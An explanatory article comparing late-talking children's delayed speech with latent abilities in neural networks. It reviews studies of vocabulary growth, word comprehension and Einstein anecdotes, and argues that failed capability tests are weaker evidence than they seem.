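# Sudden capability onset after silent competence in children and neural networks

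## What is silent competence, and why does it matter for testing AI?

Silent competence is an ability that a learner has but does not show. The idea comes up in both child psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) research. Late talkers are toddlers who speak far fewer words than others their age, with no known condition that explains it. Some parents of late talkers say their child barely spoke for a long time and then started abruptly. Similarly, some neural networks, the learning programs behind modern AI, do no better than guessing on a task for most of their training and then master it quickly. Such abrupt gains matter because AI companies and government institutes judge whether a new system is dangerous largely by testing it on tasks.

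### A late-talking child

Byrnes (2021), in *Late-talking kids and “Einstein syndrome”*, described a younger son who spoke perhaps seven words at about eighteen months and still about seven well into age two, though a couple of them had changed. Byrnes, a physicist who also writes about neuroscience, noted that the boy understood speech very well, sang recognisable tunes, copied animal noises and had invented many gestures, with sound effects, for particular foods and activities. He seemed to want to talk but be unable to. A few months later his spoken vocabulary began to grow fast, without any treatment, and Byrnes added a cheerful update to the post. A later update reported that progress had slowed a great deal after the burst and that at four the boy had an obvious language delay.

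One reader of the post reported hardly talking until about age three and a half. According to the reader's parents, the change from very few words to full, complex sentences then happened almost overnight. Byrnes replied that this fitted his existing view about machines, that a learner can get a long way by passively predicting what it will hear next, with little or no practice at speaking.

These are anecdotes, and they disagree about how fast the change happened. A second reader remembered it taking a month or two. Byrnes (2023), in *Late-talking kid part 3*, wrote that the son's burst lasted three to six months and gave his earlier total as ten words, not the seven reported in the first post. Nobody counted words week by week, and several of the stories are family memories from decades ago. People with striking stories, often ones that ended well, are also more likely to respond to a post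 about late talking. Under Byrnes (2022), *More notes from raising a late-talking kid*, for example, a parent mentioned a son who started to speak at six and spoke three languages at sixteen. People also predicted poorly. One reader of the first post felt very confident that the boy's speech would be normal within two years, and Byrnes, who knew how well he understood, was not worried either.

### Competence and performance

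Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the actual use of language in concrete situations. Limited memory, distraction and slips all affect performance, so linguists have to infer the rules from imperfect speech. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". By contrast, someone who speaks only English and fails to follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

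The terms "competence" and "performance" have since spread well beyond grammar. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions. They chose this wording to avoid presupposing human-like knowledge. In this wider use, competence is what a learner can do under some suitable conditions, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion or test. A latent capability is a competence that the usual test does not reveal. Its onset is when it first shows in behaviour.

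Developmental psychologists apply the distinction by changing the test. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but Firestone recounts that they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support than at one in which it rests on a surface. They may drop the toys because their hands are clumsy. Changing the test can also support the conclusion that an ability is absent. Chimpanzees have the wrong vocal tract for spoken English, so researchers raised one, Nim, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This made it safer to conclude that Nim lacked the competence, but that conclusion still depends on whether the researchers correctly guessed what could have hidden it.

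A recent experiment illustrates how much children's results can depend on the test. Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, asked whether three-year-olds can say that they do not know something. An experimenter hid one of three toy animals in a box, and the child, who had seen all three but not which one went in, had to say whether they knew which it was. In two earlier studies of this kind, young children admitted ignorance in only 22 and 30 percent of trials. In the new experiment, a partner who needed the answer to win a sticker asked the question, and three-year-olds admitted ignorance in 81 percent of trials when they looked through a blurry window and 63 percent when their side of the box was opaque. Children who could see the animal almost never claimed ignorance, so the rise does not come from a general habit of saying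 no. But children tested without the partner still admitted ignorance in about 45 percent of trials, and with some thirty children in each study, the difference from 63 percent was not statistically reliable. The children knew more about their own ignorance than the older tests had shown, but it remains unclear which change to the test revealed it.

Researchers can still disagree about what a given failure in such results means. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* defends the view that children from about four can reason about other people's beliefs, but that confusing test questions can hide this ability. A rival account holds that the competence itself is still limited. Some psychologists would rather drop the distinction between competence and performance. In *Working Memory Capacity as a Dynamic Process*, Simmering and Perone (2013) surveyed nearly 200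 tasks and conditions from 50 papers on how much children can hold in mind, and found that estimates for children of the same age varied widely with the task. They rejected the idea of a true capacity behind the scores, arguing that claims about competence can't be proved wrong because nobody can measure it.

That objection is a good one against anyone who explains every failed test by saying the ability may have been hidden. It is much weaker against someone who specifies the conditions under which the ability should appear, because others can then test for it under those conditions, as happened with the babies, who passed, and Nim, who failed.

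Performance can also overstate competence. Byrnes's son went through a phase of saying "I see a stop sign" at any street sign, but he never said "stop sign" or "I see" alone. The phrase worked more like one long word for him, though a stranger would have thought he knew the grammar to build a five-word sentence.

### How a network learns

A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network receives an example and produces an output, and a formula measures the error as a single number, the loss. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. This process repeats over a great many examples.

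A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss on each piece is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The loss is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is one half, and about 4.6 when *p* is 1 percent. The loss can therefore fall steadily while the model's top guess is still wrong, since the probability of the right answer may rise from 1 percent to 30 percent while another answer remains more probable.

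A network can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers keep some test examples out of training to find out whether it has learned something that carries over. Grokking is when a network starts to succeed on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Developers also save copies of a model at different moments in its training, called checkpoints, which let them go back and test earlier versions of it. Psychologists can't do this with a child. Scale refers to the number of weights in a model, the amount of data and the amount of computation used to train it. An emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, with an apparently abrupt change between them.

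People use a trained language model by giving it a prompt, the text it responds to, and the response depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Elicitation means trying to bring out an ability the model already has, using prompts, tools, extra attempts or a little further training. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case where language models did worse than people on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, but only the people had been given instructions and practice. When the prompt included a few examples, the models did as well as the people or better.

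Testing networks also partly answers the complaint that nobody can measure competence. A tester can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or compare the probabilities the model gives to each sentence. The second method often gets better results. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating the probabilities as the model's competence and the prompted answers as its performance. Testers can then express competence as a number, although the probabilities are themselves an output of the model and may miss abilities that need several steps of work.

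In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish behavioural evidence, which comes from test answers, from representational evidence, which is information that a researcher can decode from the network's internal activity. The model's behaviour may not depend on that information. To get mechanistic evidence, the researcher alters the information and checks whether the behaviour changes. They consider this the strongest kind of evidence but report that it is scarce and mostly confined to small models and narrow tasks, because it requires access to the weights.

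### Three meanings of "sudden"

A report that an ability appeared suddenly can describe quite different events.

**The learner changes quickly.** The ability forms in a short time, and little of it exists beforehand. Frequent tests of almost any kind would detect the change, and so would inspecting the network's internals.

**All-or-nothing marking can make a gradual change look sudden.** Suppose a pupil's chance of getting each step of a sum right gradually rises from 80 to 95 percent. The pupil's score on ten-step sums then rises from about 11 to about 60 percent, if errors are independent and a sum counts only when every step is right. A teacher who marked each step would see only the rise from 80 to 95 percent.

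**An existing ability becomes accessible** when an obstacle is removed. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who fails to do a sum mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper. They also discuss an experimental language model that can rework its internal state a variable number of times before answering. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. With the same weights throughout, it preferred "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks" after more.

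Real cases mix problems of access with changes in the learner. Millière and Rathkopf count one well-known instance of grokking as a matter of access, because the network had already formed a general method for its arithmetic task while memorised answers still interfered with the results. But removing those answers also changed the learner.

Byrnes's son is also hard to classify. Understanding a word and producing it are different abilities, and he clearly had only the first, so his good understanding doesn't show that speech was there all along and only needed an outlet. Van Duijn and colleagues face a similar puzzle with models that correctly predict what another person will do but then fail to act on the prediction. The models may lack the capacity, they may have it but not use it until prompted, or they may have the information without it being connected to their choice of action.

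### The argument about testing

The worry that silent competence raises for AI takes four steps.

1. Learners can hold abilities that do not show in their behaviour.
2. These abilities can appear abruptly.
3. A behavioural evaluation, which judges what a model can do from its outputs on set tasks, registers only what shows.
4. So a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could enable large-scale harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping to make weapons.

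Premise 3 is close to true by definition, although what shows depends on how hard the testers try to elicit it. Van Duijn and colleagues accept something near premise 1 when they write that failing a single test does not prove that a capacity is absent, and that passing one does not prove that it is present. The difficulty is in the step to the conclusion, because premises 1 and 2 concern what can happen, while how weak a failed test is as evidence depends on how often it happens.

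Suppose a tester initially gives a model a 50 percent chance of having a certain dangerous capability, and a model without it always fails the test. If a capable model would fail one time in ten, a failure lowers the probability to about 9 percent, so it is fairly strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. If a capable model would fail six times in ten, a failure lowers the probability only to about 38 percent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often capable models fail, and good elicitation is meant to lower that rate.

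Premise 2 affects how long a test result stays valid. If the network itself changes quickly, a correct result at one checkpoint may be out of date by the next. Sudden jumps caused by all-or-nothing scoring are a milder problem, because testers can score the intermediate steps and see the ability developing. The problem is harder when the model already has an ability that the test prompts fail to elicit. The result is then wrong from the start, and after release a user may happen on a prompt that elicits the ability without any further training.

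The recollections of Byrnes and his readers are too little evidence to support premise 2 for children. Supporting it requires studies that counted the words of many late talkers as they grew.

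## Do late-talking children start speaking suddenly?

Clinicians commonly count a two-year-old as a late talker if the child says fewer than 50 different words and does not yet put two words together, according to *Late Language Emergence* by the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA). Some researchers accept either sign alone. Others ask parents to tick the words their child says on a standard list, then classify roughly the lowest-scoring tenth for that age as late talkers. On one such list, the cut-off for the lowest tenth at 24 months is 66 words, while the median is 279, according to *Examining Early Vocabulary Growth Trajectories in Late Talkers* (Singletary, Jiang and colleagues, 2025).

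By these definitions, about 10 to 20 percent of two-year-olds are late talkers. ASHA reports that boys are three times as likely as girls to talk late. It also reports a rate of 23 percent among children with a family history of late talking and 12 percent among those without.

About 50 to 70 percent of late talkers reach the normal range on language tests by late preschool or school age. Clinicians call these children late bloomers, a label they can apply only in hindsight. *Speech and Language Skills of Low-Risk Preterm and Full-Term Late Talkers* (Suttora, Guarini and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that 6 to 44 percent of late talkers have lasting difficulties. The estimates are higher in studies with looser entry criteria and more mixed groups. By ASHA's figures, 20 percent of former late talkers had a language impairment at age seven, compared with 11 percent of other children.

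Late talkers can catch up without a burst. A child who knows 45 words passes a 50-word cutoff by learning five more. Williams and Elbert (2003) also note in *A Prospective Longitudinal Study of Phonological Development in Late Talkers* that researchers have often seen late talkers only once a year. Yearly tests cannot show whether a child started speaking suddenly or progressed steadily.

### Word counts between two and three

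Rescorla, Mirak and Singh (2000), in *Vocabulary Growth in Late Talkers*, followed 28 late talkers whose understanding of language and nonverbal ability were normal for their age. About every two months until the child turned three, a parent marked which of about 300 common words the child used spontaneously. The children averaged 18 words at 24 months, 89 at 30 months and 195 at 36 months. Children not selected for late talking average 150 to 180 words on the same list at 24 months, so the late talkers were about a year behind.

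These averages rise fairly steadily, but they would do so even if every child had started speaking suddenly. If each of 28 children jumped from 20 words to 300 in a single week, and those weeks were scattered over the year, the group's average would still climb gradually from month to month.

Rescorla and colleagues therefore drew a separate curve for each child. The curves seemed to fall into two groups, which the researchers divided by vocabulary size at 30 months. Eleven children had a spurt between 26 and 32 months. They reached 150 to 180 words by 30 months and nearly the whole list by 34 months. The other 17 averaged fewer than 30 words at 30 months and did not reach 150 to 180 until 36 months.

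Going from 150 or 180 words to about 300 in four months means learning roughly seven to nine listed words a week. The slower group added around five or six a week once its progress picked up. Seven to nine a week is fast for a child who had spent months on a handful of words, and a parent would certainly notice it, but the change is still spread over months.

The method limits how much the curves can show. The list had only about 300 words, so it understates the fastest children's vocabulary growth. Not every child had a full set of counts; 22 of the 28 had at least four, and two had only two. Sorting the children by their vocabulary at 30 months guaranteed that one group would be ahead at that age, but not that the gap would be about sixfold or that the fast group's growth would be so steep.

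The late talkers' progress between ages two and three looked much like other children's progress between one and two. Rescorla and colleagues judged the fast group's spurt at least as dramatic as the one other researchers had recorded in ordinary toddlers, though researchers dispute whether ordinary toddlers really switch from slow to fast learning. Names for things made up a larger share of the fast group's words during its spurt. In the slower group, that share rose in the months when the children added the most words.

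Grammar lagged behind vocabulary. At age three, 79 percent of 34 late talkers from the same cohort scored in the average range on a picture-naming test, but only 24 percent did on a measure of the grammar in their speech. At least up to their third birthday, these children usually learned words well before sentences, unlike the children in stories who go straight from silence to full sentences.

### Where the curves part

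The children in that study were already two when the counting began, but Singletary and colleagues started much earlier, with 199 children from low-income families in Ohio. Mothers filled in a word checklist up to four times when their child was between 8 and 30 months old. At the last visit, the researchers classed 58 of the children (29 percent) as late talkers because they scored in the lowest tenth for their age and sex.

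They then modelled each group's growth with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln(*V* + 1) = *a* + *b* × age in months

Here *V* is the estimated number of words the child says, *a* sets the starting level and *b* is the growth rate. The rate was 0.31 for the other children, which means their vocabulary grew by about 36 percent a month and doubled in a little over two months. The late talkers' rate was 0.15, or about 16 percent a month, which doubles vocabulary in a little over four and a half months. At around 24 months, mothers reported an average of 41 words for the late talkers and 368 for the others.

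Late talkers and other children had almost the same estimated vocabulary at 8 months. The difference became statistically reliable at 10 months and reached a moderate size at 11 months, when the average child in either group said only a few words. Singletary and colleagues do not propose screening babies at that age, because individual children vary too much. But the result suggests that the late talkers as a group were falling behind almost from their first words, a year or more before anyone would have called them late talkers.

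This design could hardly have revealed an abrupt start. The researchers grouped children by their score at the last visit, so they classed a child who suddenly began talking shortly before that visit as an ordinary talker. They did not record any burst that came later. The late-talking group was therefore almost certain to show a fairly flat line, and fitting a straight line to at most four points per child would have smoothed out a jump anyway. Singletary and colleagues argue that sorting by the final score creates no statistical artefact, because the model assumes nothing about how vocabulary changed before the last visit. That may justify comparing the groups, but it does not show whether late talkers start speaking suddenly.

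They also allow that longer records might have shown the late talkers following a curve similar to their peers', only later. Rescorla's fast group followed such a curve, and her records begin near the age at which the Ohio records stop. But the two samples differ in family income and in how the researchers chose the children, so joining their curves gives only suggestive evidence.

Williams and Elbert made the closest observations, recording five late talkers every month for 10 to 12 months, both in free play and with prompts. Three of the five caught up by 33 to 35 months of age, meaning that their range of speech sounds, syllable patterns and consonant accuracy were similar to those of other children their age. These criteria measure pronunciation, which tends to improve more slowly than vocabulary in late talkers, and provide little evidence of how abruptly the children began to talk.

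### First phrases after age four

Autistic children are not usually counted as late talkers, because autism offers an explanation for the delay, but they are the best evidence that speech can begin very late. *Predictors of Phrase and Fluent Speech in Children With Autism and Severe Language Delay* (Wodka, Mathy and Kalb, 2013) examined data on 535 autistic children aged eight or older who had not spoken in phrases before age four. By the time of the study, 70 percent had begun to speak in phrases and 47 percent spoke fluently. Children with higher nonverbal intelligence and milder social difficulties were more likely to reach either stage and tended to reach it earlier.

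So silence at four is a poor reason to conclude that a child will never talk. But Wodka and colleagues studied whether and at what age children began to speak, and such data don't distinguish a child who moves from single words to phrases over two years from one who does so in two weeks.

### What remains after catching up

Follow-up studies have found traces of the delay in late bloomers even after they talked normally, although the results differ on which skills are affected. One might expect no such traces if these children had fully known the language all along and lacked only a way to express it.

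Crawshaw, Lüke and Ritterfeld (2025), in *Late Talkers’ Language, Metaphor, Theory of Mind, and Reading Skills*, followed 35 German-speaking children from age one and tested them at nine. Eight had been late talkers at two. As a group, these eight scored lower than the other 27 on spoken vocabulary and on understanding grammar and metaphors. They also did worse at interpreting short stories in which characters might lie, joke or speak sarcastically. The two groups did not differ significantly in reading, in the grammar they produced, or on a second test of understanding other people's minds.

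With only eight children in the group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in reading. Two of the eight had also met the criteria for developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with language that has no known medical cause, so the lower averages do not describe late bloomers alone.

Studies that followed larger groups into adolescence suggest the same. Rescorla tested 26 former late talkers at 17, along with 23 peers who had been similar to them in age, family background and nonverbal ability as toddlers. The former late talkers scored in the average range on every language and reading task, but lower than their peers on vocabulary, grammar and verbal memory. They had also been weaker in these areas at 13. At 17, their reading and writing did not differ significantly from their peers'.

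Crawshaw and colleagues also review another cohort, which showed nearly the opposite pattern. Of 56 children with early language problems, 26 had apparently recovered by age five and a half. At 15, these 26 did about as well as other teenagers on vocabulary and comprehension but worse on literacy and on processing the sounds of words. The two cohorts entered their studies at different ages and took different tests, which may explain some of the conflict.

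These results do not rule out hidden ability in particular children. A child might understand a great deal at two and still have slightly weaker language at 17, for instance because the cause of the delay has some lasting effect. But the results do count against the most hopeful view of late blooming, that the child already had a normal or superior command of language and had not yet shown it in speech.

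### Sowell's and Camarata's families

The economist Thomas Sowell, who had a late-talking son, did much to popularise that hopeful reading. He gave the name "Einstein syndrome" to a pattern in which bright, analytical children talk late although they hear and understand well. According to the article *Einsteins syndrome* by Bengtsson, a Norwegian practitioner, Sowell found his cases by describing his son's development in a newspaper column, and 46 families who recognised the description got in touch. He later compared them with 239 families studied by Stephen Camarata, a speech and language specialist, and the results largely agreed.

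The children in Sowell's families were mostly boys. They had very good memories and liked puzzles, computers and music. Close relatives were often engineers, scientists or mathematicians, and several family members typically played an instrument. Nearly half the children had below-average social skills. Bengtsson adds that when such children begin to talk, it often happens very quickly.

In *Late-talking kids and “Einstein syndrome”*, Byrnes credits Sowell with making the public aware of bright late talkers but recommends Camarata's later book as much better informed. Camarata was a late talker himself and has a late-talking child. His book covers many causes of late talking, including autism and apraxia (difficulty planning the movements of speech).

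Sowell's recruitment method makes his families' characteristics hard to interpret. Parents wrote in because they saw their own child in his account of a bright boy, so we would expect a high proportion of bright boys among the replies whether or not the syndrome exists. Readers who write in to an economist's column are also likely to be better educated than most, and parents whose child was still struggling at ten had less reason to recognise the story. Bengtsson doesn't say how Camarata found the 239 families. If they also came forward because the description fitted, the surveys may agree because they share a recruitment method.

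Researchers could collect many cases of abrupt starts and still not know how common they are. If a country had half a million children who talked late and one in a thousand began abruptly, there would be 500 such children, more than the 285 families in the two surveys combined. To estimate a rate, researchers need to choose the children before anyone knows how they turned out, as Rescorla did.

The other difficulty is that accounts like Bengtsson's rely on memory. Bengtsson recalls a son who could hum 30 different tunes at 16 months. At three and a half, the boy was saying "I", "you" and other simple words when he suddenly produced elaborate sentences, such as one proposing to give somebody a warm welcome. By this account, he began to talk almost overnight and nearly without mistakes in both Norwegian and Danish.

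The story may well be accurate, but the boy was already talking a little, so the leap was from simple words to complex sentences. The account gives no dates for the last day he used only simple words or the first day he used complex sentences. Parents may remember the first astonishing sentence and forget the clumsy ones that led up to it. Even Byrnes's two written accounts of his son's early vocabulary disagree, though they are only two years apart.

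Bengtsson suggests that in analytical children, the parts of the brain needed for language may be used for something else until the child is ready to speak. The article includes no brain measurements to support this.

### Einstein's own first words

The evidence about Albert Einstein is weaker than the syndrome's name implies. The strongest claim is that he could not speak until he was three. *Einstein’s Concepts*, a 1972 press report, repeated this from the *New York Times* and linked his silence to his later ideas about space and time. *late talking*, a post on the blog Languagehat, retells the story as a joke. The silent boy says at supper that the soup is too hot, and when his parents ask why he never spoke before, he replies that until now everything was in order. The post names no source for the joke.

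Older accounts of Einstein's childhood are less dramatic. *The Legend of the Dull-Witted Child Who Grew Up to Be a Genius* (2014), an unsigned blog post, draws on statements by Einstein and his sister Maja. In old age, Einstein told his biographer Carl Seelig that he had started to talk comparatively late and that his worried parents had consulted a doctor. Maja also said, in recollections from 1924, that he had talked late, but she was about two and a half years younger than he was, so she must have heard this from others.

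Maja's recollections also include a remark that suggests Albert spoke before he was three. When he was two and a half, the family showed him his newborn sister. He apparently expected a toy, because he asked where its wheels were. His grandparents had visited when he was two, and in a letter from that time they mentioned nothing unusual about his development. They wrote with delight about his good behaviour and his "drollige Einfälle", or funny ideas. This letter is the only one of these documents that dates from his early childhood.

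The blog post suggests that the worry may have come more from an over-ambitious mother than from any real delay. This is a guess, and the doctor's visit suggests that the parents at least saw a problem. The wheels remark is family lore too, and nobody recorded how many words Einstein had at 24 months, so he may have been a late talker by the modern cut-off or merely a little slow. The family's testimony doesn't describe a sudden start. Maja remembered him softly repeating his sentences to himself until he was about seven, which sounds more like a long period of practice.

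### How many abrupt starts have dates?

Recollections of children who started speaking overnight are easy to find. Bengtsson and the reader of Byrnes's post each tell one. Under *late talking*, a commenter mentions a brother-in-law who supposedly said nothing until he was three and then immediately spoke in full sentences. The commenter's "supposedly" suggests that this story is family hearsay.

Dated records show rapid growth over several months in some late talkers. Rescorla and colleagues documented it in 11 of their 28 late talkers (39 percent), and their figures fit Byrnes's later estimate that his son's burst took three to six months. The group was small, and all the children came from middle-class or wealthier families and understood language well, so the percentage may not hold for late talkers in general.

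No count of this kind records a child going from near silence to fluent sentences within days. Counts taken two months apart could not have dated such a change precisely, although a jump from 20 words to 300 would have been obvious from one list to the next. An average over 11 children can also hide one or two who changed much faster than the rest. Overnight starts may happen, but the evidence for them still comes from memory, while the dated evidence supports bursts that last for months.

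## How much language can a silent child have?

A two-year-old who says 20 words may understand 30 words or 300, and counting spoken words can't show which. Asking the child to point or fetch things only partly solves the problem, because toddlers often ignore requests they understand. Researchers therefore need a response that requires no speech and very little cooperation. From about six months of age, children can give one by looking at something.

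### Looking while listening

In a looking-while-listening test, a child sits in front of two pictures, such as a ball and a shoe, and hears "Look at the ball! Can you find it?" A camera or eye tracker records where the child looks. *Improving the robustness of infant lexical processing speed measures* explains that people, including adults, tend to look at an object when somebody names it. The test depends on this habit.

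*Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank, Marchman and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual scores. One is accuracy, the time the child spends looking at the ball divided by the time spent looking at either picture, within a fixed period after the word "ball" begins. If a child looks at the ball for 2.4 seconds and at the shoe for 1.2, accuracy is 0.67. A child who doesn't know the word should average about 0.5.

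Reaction time is how long the child's eyes take to reach the ball. Researchers calculate it only from trials in which the child is looking at the shoe when the word begins, since a child already looking at the ball has no reason to look away. Frank and colleagues also discarded any reaction time under 367 milliseconds, because such a fast shift was probably not a response to the word. An average session in their data produced about 15 usable trials, of which only five or six gave a reaction time under these rules, so one child's speed score is quite noisy.

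Most of these tests use words that children of that age usually know, so they show how quickly and reliably a child recognises familiar words but are a poor measure of vocabulary size.

### What babies understand

Bergelson and Swingley (2012), in *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns*, used a version of this test with 33 babies and 16 words for food-related things and body parts. Most children say their first words at around twelve months, and many psychologists believed that babies did not understand words before about nine months.

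Each baby sat on the lap of a parent, who heard a sentence through headphones and repeated it aloud so that the baby would hear a familiar voice. The parent wore a visor that blocked the screen, which kept them from steering the baby towards the right picture. Because babies may prefer some pictures to others, Bergelson and Swingley compared how much a baby looked at the picture of hair when the parent said "hair" and when the parent said "banana".

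On average, the babies' looking at a picture rose by 7.4 percentage points when it was named, and 26 of the 33 babies showed an increase. For the youngest, aged six and seven months, the increase was 5.8 points. The effect is small and each word came up in only three trials, so the experiment shows that the babies as a group knew something about some of the words, but not which words any one baby knew.

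The parents seem to have been largely unaware of this knowledge. Thirty of them filled in a checklist of 395 words, and half reported that their baby understood seven or fewer. Thirteen ticked none of the words in the experiment. The same two researchers again found understanding at six to nine months in *Early word comprehension in infants* (2015), which used new words, and video clips instead of photographs.

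Both studies also found that performance improved markedly at around 14 months. In the earlier one, scores had hardly changed between six and 13 months. This looks like an abrupt gain in understanding, and parents don't seem to cause it by changing how they talk. According to Harvard's *Why do some kids learn to talk earlier than others?*, Bergelson later studied home recordings and found no fundamental difference in how caretakers interact with six- and twelve-month-olds. But the 2012 study included only seven children between 14 and 16 months old. Bergelson and Swingley also suggested that children of that age may have begun to treat the experiment as a game of finding things. If so, some of the improvement came from understanding the test.

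### Faster recognition and faster word learning

Frank and colleagues pooled 26 sets of looking-while-listening data, including the 2012 babies, to see how word recognition develops over a longer period. They had 2,555 English-speaking children aged from six months to six years. Older children recognised words faster, more accurately and more consistently. Reaction time fitted a simple rule:

log(reaction time) = *a* − *b* × log(age)

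Here *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the data. Under this rule, each doubling of age shortens reaction time by the same proportion, so children improve as much between ages one and two as between two and four. Adults practising a skill often follow a similar curve, with large gains early and smaller ones later.

This is evidence of gradual growth, but Frank and colleagues compared only smooth curves with one another, so they did not directly test for a step at 14 months. Most of the children also took the test only once, so the smooth average may hide jumps in individual children, as with the late talkers' word counts.

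In the central study of late talkers, Fernald and Marchman (2012) followed 46 typically developing children and 36 late talkers from 18 to 30 months. The late talkers who recognised familiar words more efficiently at 18 months were more likely to catch up. Children who spoke similarly therefore differed in how well they processed speech, and this difference was related to their vocabulary growth over the following year.

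Frank and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis on the pooled data and also found that children who recognised words faster at the start tended to gain vocabulary faster. Among children of the same age, vocabulary had modest correlations with reaction time (−0.35) and accuracy (0.45), so reaction time accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in vocabulary and accuracy for about 20 percent. Initial reaction time was more weakly related to later vocabulary growth, with a standardised coefficient of −0.18. With correlations of this size, predictions about any one child could be far off.

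A stronger theory is that fast word recognition and a large vocabulary each help the other develop. A child who quickly recognises "ball" in "Can you put the ball in the crate?" has more time to work out what a crate is, and a larger vocabulary might then make recognition faster. If so, children whose recognition improves most should also gain words fastest. Frank and colleagues found no sign of this. The coefficient linking the two kinds of growth was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.02. They caution that few children were tested more than once and that their model assumed vocabulary grows linearly, although it doesn't.

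Earlier studies also disagree about the link between recognition and later vocabulary. After the first reports, the link held up in children born preterm and in Fernald and Marchman's late talkers, but later studies, most of which measured only speed, found it inconsistently. The cause of the link is also unclear. Fast recognition may help children learn words, a large vocabulary may speed up recognition, or general cognitive ability may improve both.

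### Late talkers often understand less

Rescorla's 28 late talkers all had normal comprehension because she selected them for it, so they can't show how common normal comprehension is among late talkers. Less selective studies suggest that many late talkers are behind in understanding as well as in speech. Rescorla describes a small 1991 study by Thal and colleagues in which four of ten late talkers were still delayed a year later, and those four had also been behind in comprehension at the start. In an Italian study covered in the review *Developmental Language Disorder*, late talkers at 29 months were more likely than other children to have trouble understanding talk about absent things, and to be weak in gesture and in imitating words.

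*Assessing receptive verb knowledge in late talkers and autistic children* (Horvath and Arunachalam, 2023) compared 14 late talkers with 31 other children at an average age of about 28 months. On a standard comprehension test with a population average of 100, the late talkers averaged 88 and the others 114. The comparison children scored unusually high, probably in part because nearly all the families included a parent with a degree, but the late talkers still scored below the population average.

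The same children then watched pairs of film clips, such as one of clapping and one of stretching, and heard a voice ask for one of them. Horvath and Arunachalam counted a verb as known if the child looked at the right clip at least 15 percent more after the request. When they scored both groups from 0.9 to 2.4 seconds after the clips reappeared, the late talkers knew 35 percent of the verbs and the others 49 percent. When they scored the late talkers from 1.55 to 3.05 seconds instead, the figure rose to 51 percent.

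A test that allowed too little time would therefore have made the late talkers appear to know fewer verbs than they did. But this doesn't show that the groups knew equally many. Horvath and Arunachalam chose each group's scoring period by finding where, in the same data, that group began to favour the right clip, which tends to inflate the score. Some children will also pass the 15 percent mark by luck on verbs they don't know. The late talkers first glanced at the right clip as quickly as the others but took longer to settle on it, and Horvath and Arunachalam suggest that the late talkers may have known the verbs less securely.

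Other experiments also had mixed results. Studies in the review *Eye-tracking studies on developmental language disorder* found that late talkers notice slight mispronunciations of familiar words, and that hearing a word brings related words to mind, so they store the words they understand in some detail. *Lexical Leveraging in Novel Word Learning* reports that results on learning new words conflict. When researchers tried to teach toddlers twelve new words over several sessions, late talkers learned fewer than other children, but some simpler experiments found the two groups more alike.

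Rescorla proposes that late talkers differ from other children by degree, in a set of skills that includes hearing speech sounds, remembering words and planning the movements of speech. A child who is weak mainly in planning movements might understand nearly everything, while one who has trouble distinguishing speech sounds would probably be behind in both understanding and speaking.

### Understanding without any speech

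The clearest case of language without speech comes from *Understanding Language Without Ability to Speak* (Lenneberg, 1962), which describes a boy who had never been able to talk but answered grammatically complex questions and followed spoken instructions. Some of the instructions came from a tape recorder. This matters because a person who says "pick up the cup" may also glance at the cup, and a child can follow the glance without understanding the words.

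The case refutes the theory that children must practise speaking in order to learn a language. Lenneberg later distinguished between acquiring a language and beginning to say things, and argued that a child whose speech is blocked can show that he has acquired a language only by showing that he understands it. The boy's inability to produce speech was lasting, however. His case proves that such a large gap between understanding and speech is possible, but it doesn't show how many late talkers have one.

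Even children whose obstacle to speech is physical often have trouble understanding language. *Factors associated with spoken language comprehension in children with cerebral palsy* found five studies in which children who could not speak, or who had trouble with the movements of speech, understood less than those who spoke well. One of them, a study of 48 teenagers, linked speech problems to poorer comprehension overall but not to poorer understanding of grammar.

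In *Sub-groups of spoken language and broader communication skills*, Saul, Cooke and colleagues (2026) measured understanding, speech and other communication in 193 British children aged four to 12 who spoke very little or not at all. Most were autistic. The researchers then used a statistical method to sort the 181 children with complete data into groups with similar profiles. Two groups, totalling 56 children (31 percent), understood distinctly more than they could say. In the other 125 children, speech was roughly in line with understanding or somewhat ahead of it. The researchers also cite a study of 1,579 minimally verbal autistic people aged five to 18, a quarter of whom understood much more than they said.

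These figures could be too low. For 19 percent of the children, a parent or teacher was certain that the child would not understand or follow the instructions, so Saul and colleagues skipped the comprehension task and recorded the lowest score. If any of those adults were wrong, the study counted a child with hidden understanding as having none. But the measures covered only basic language. Parents reported on 51 early words, and the picture task tested 12. A child of seven or eight with a high score understood a good deal for this group, but that is far from a full command of English.

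### Facilitated communication

Some parents and teachers came to believe in a much larger hidden ability. In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a person with little or no speech while the person points to letters. These people, many of them autistic or with severe intellectual disabilities, appeared to write fluent sentences. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* reports that some of the messages typed in the United States contained allegations of sexual abuse.

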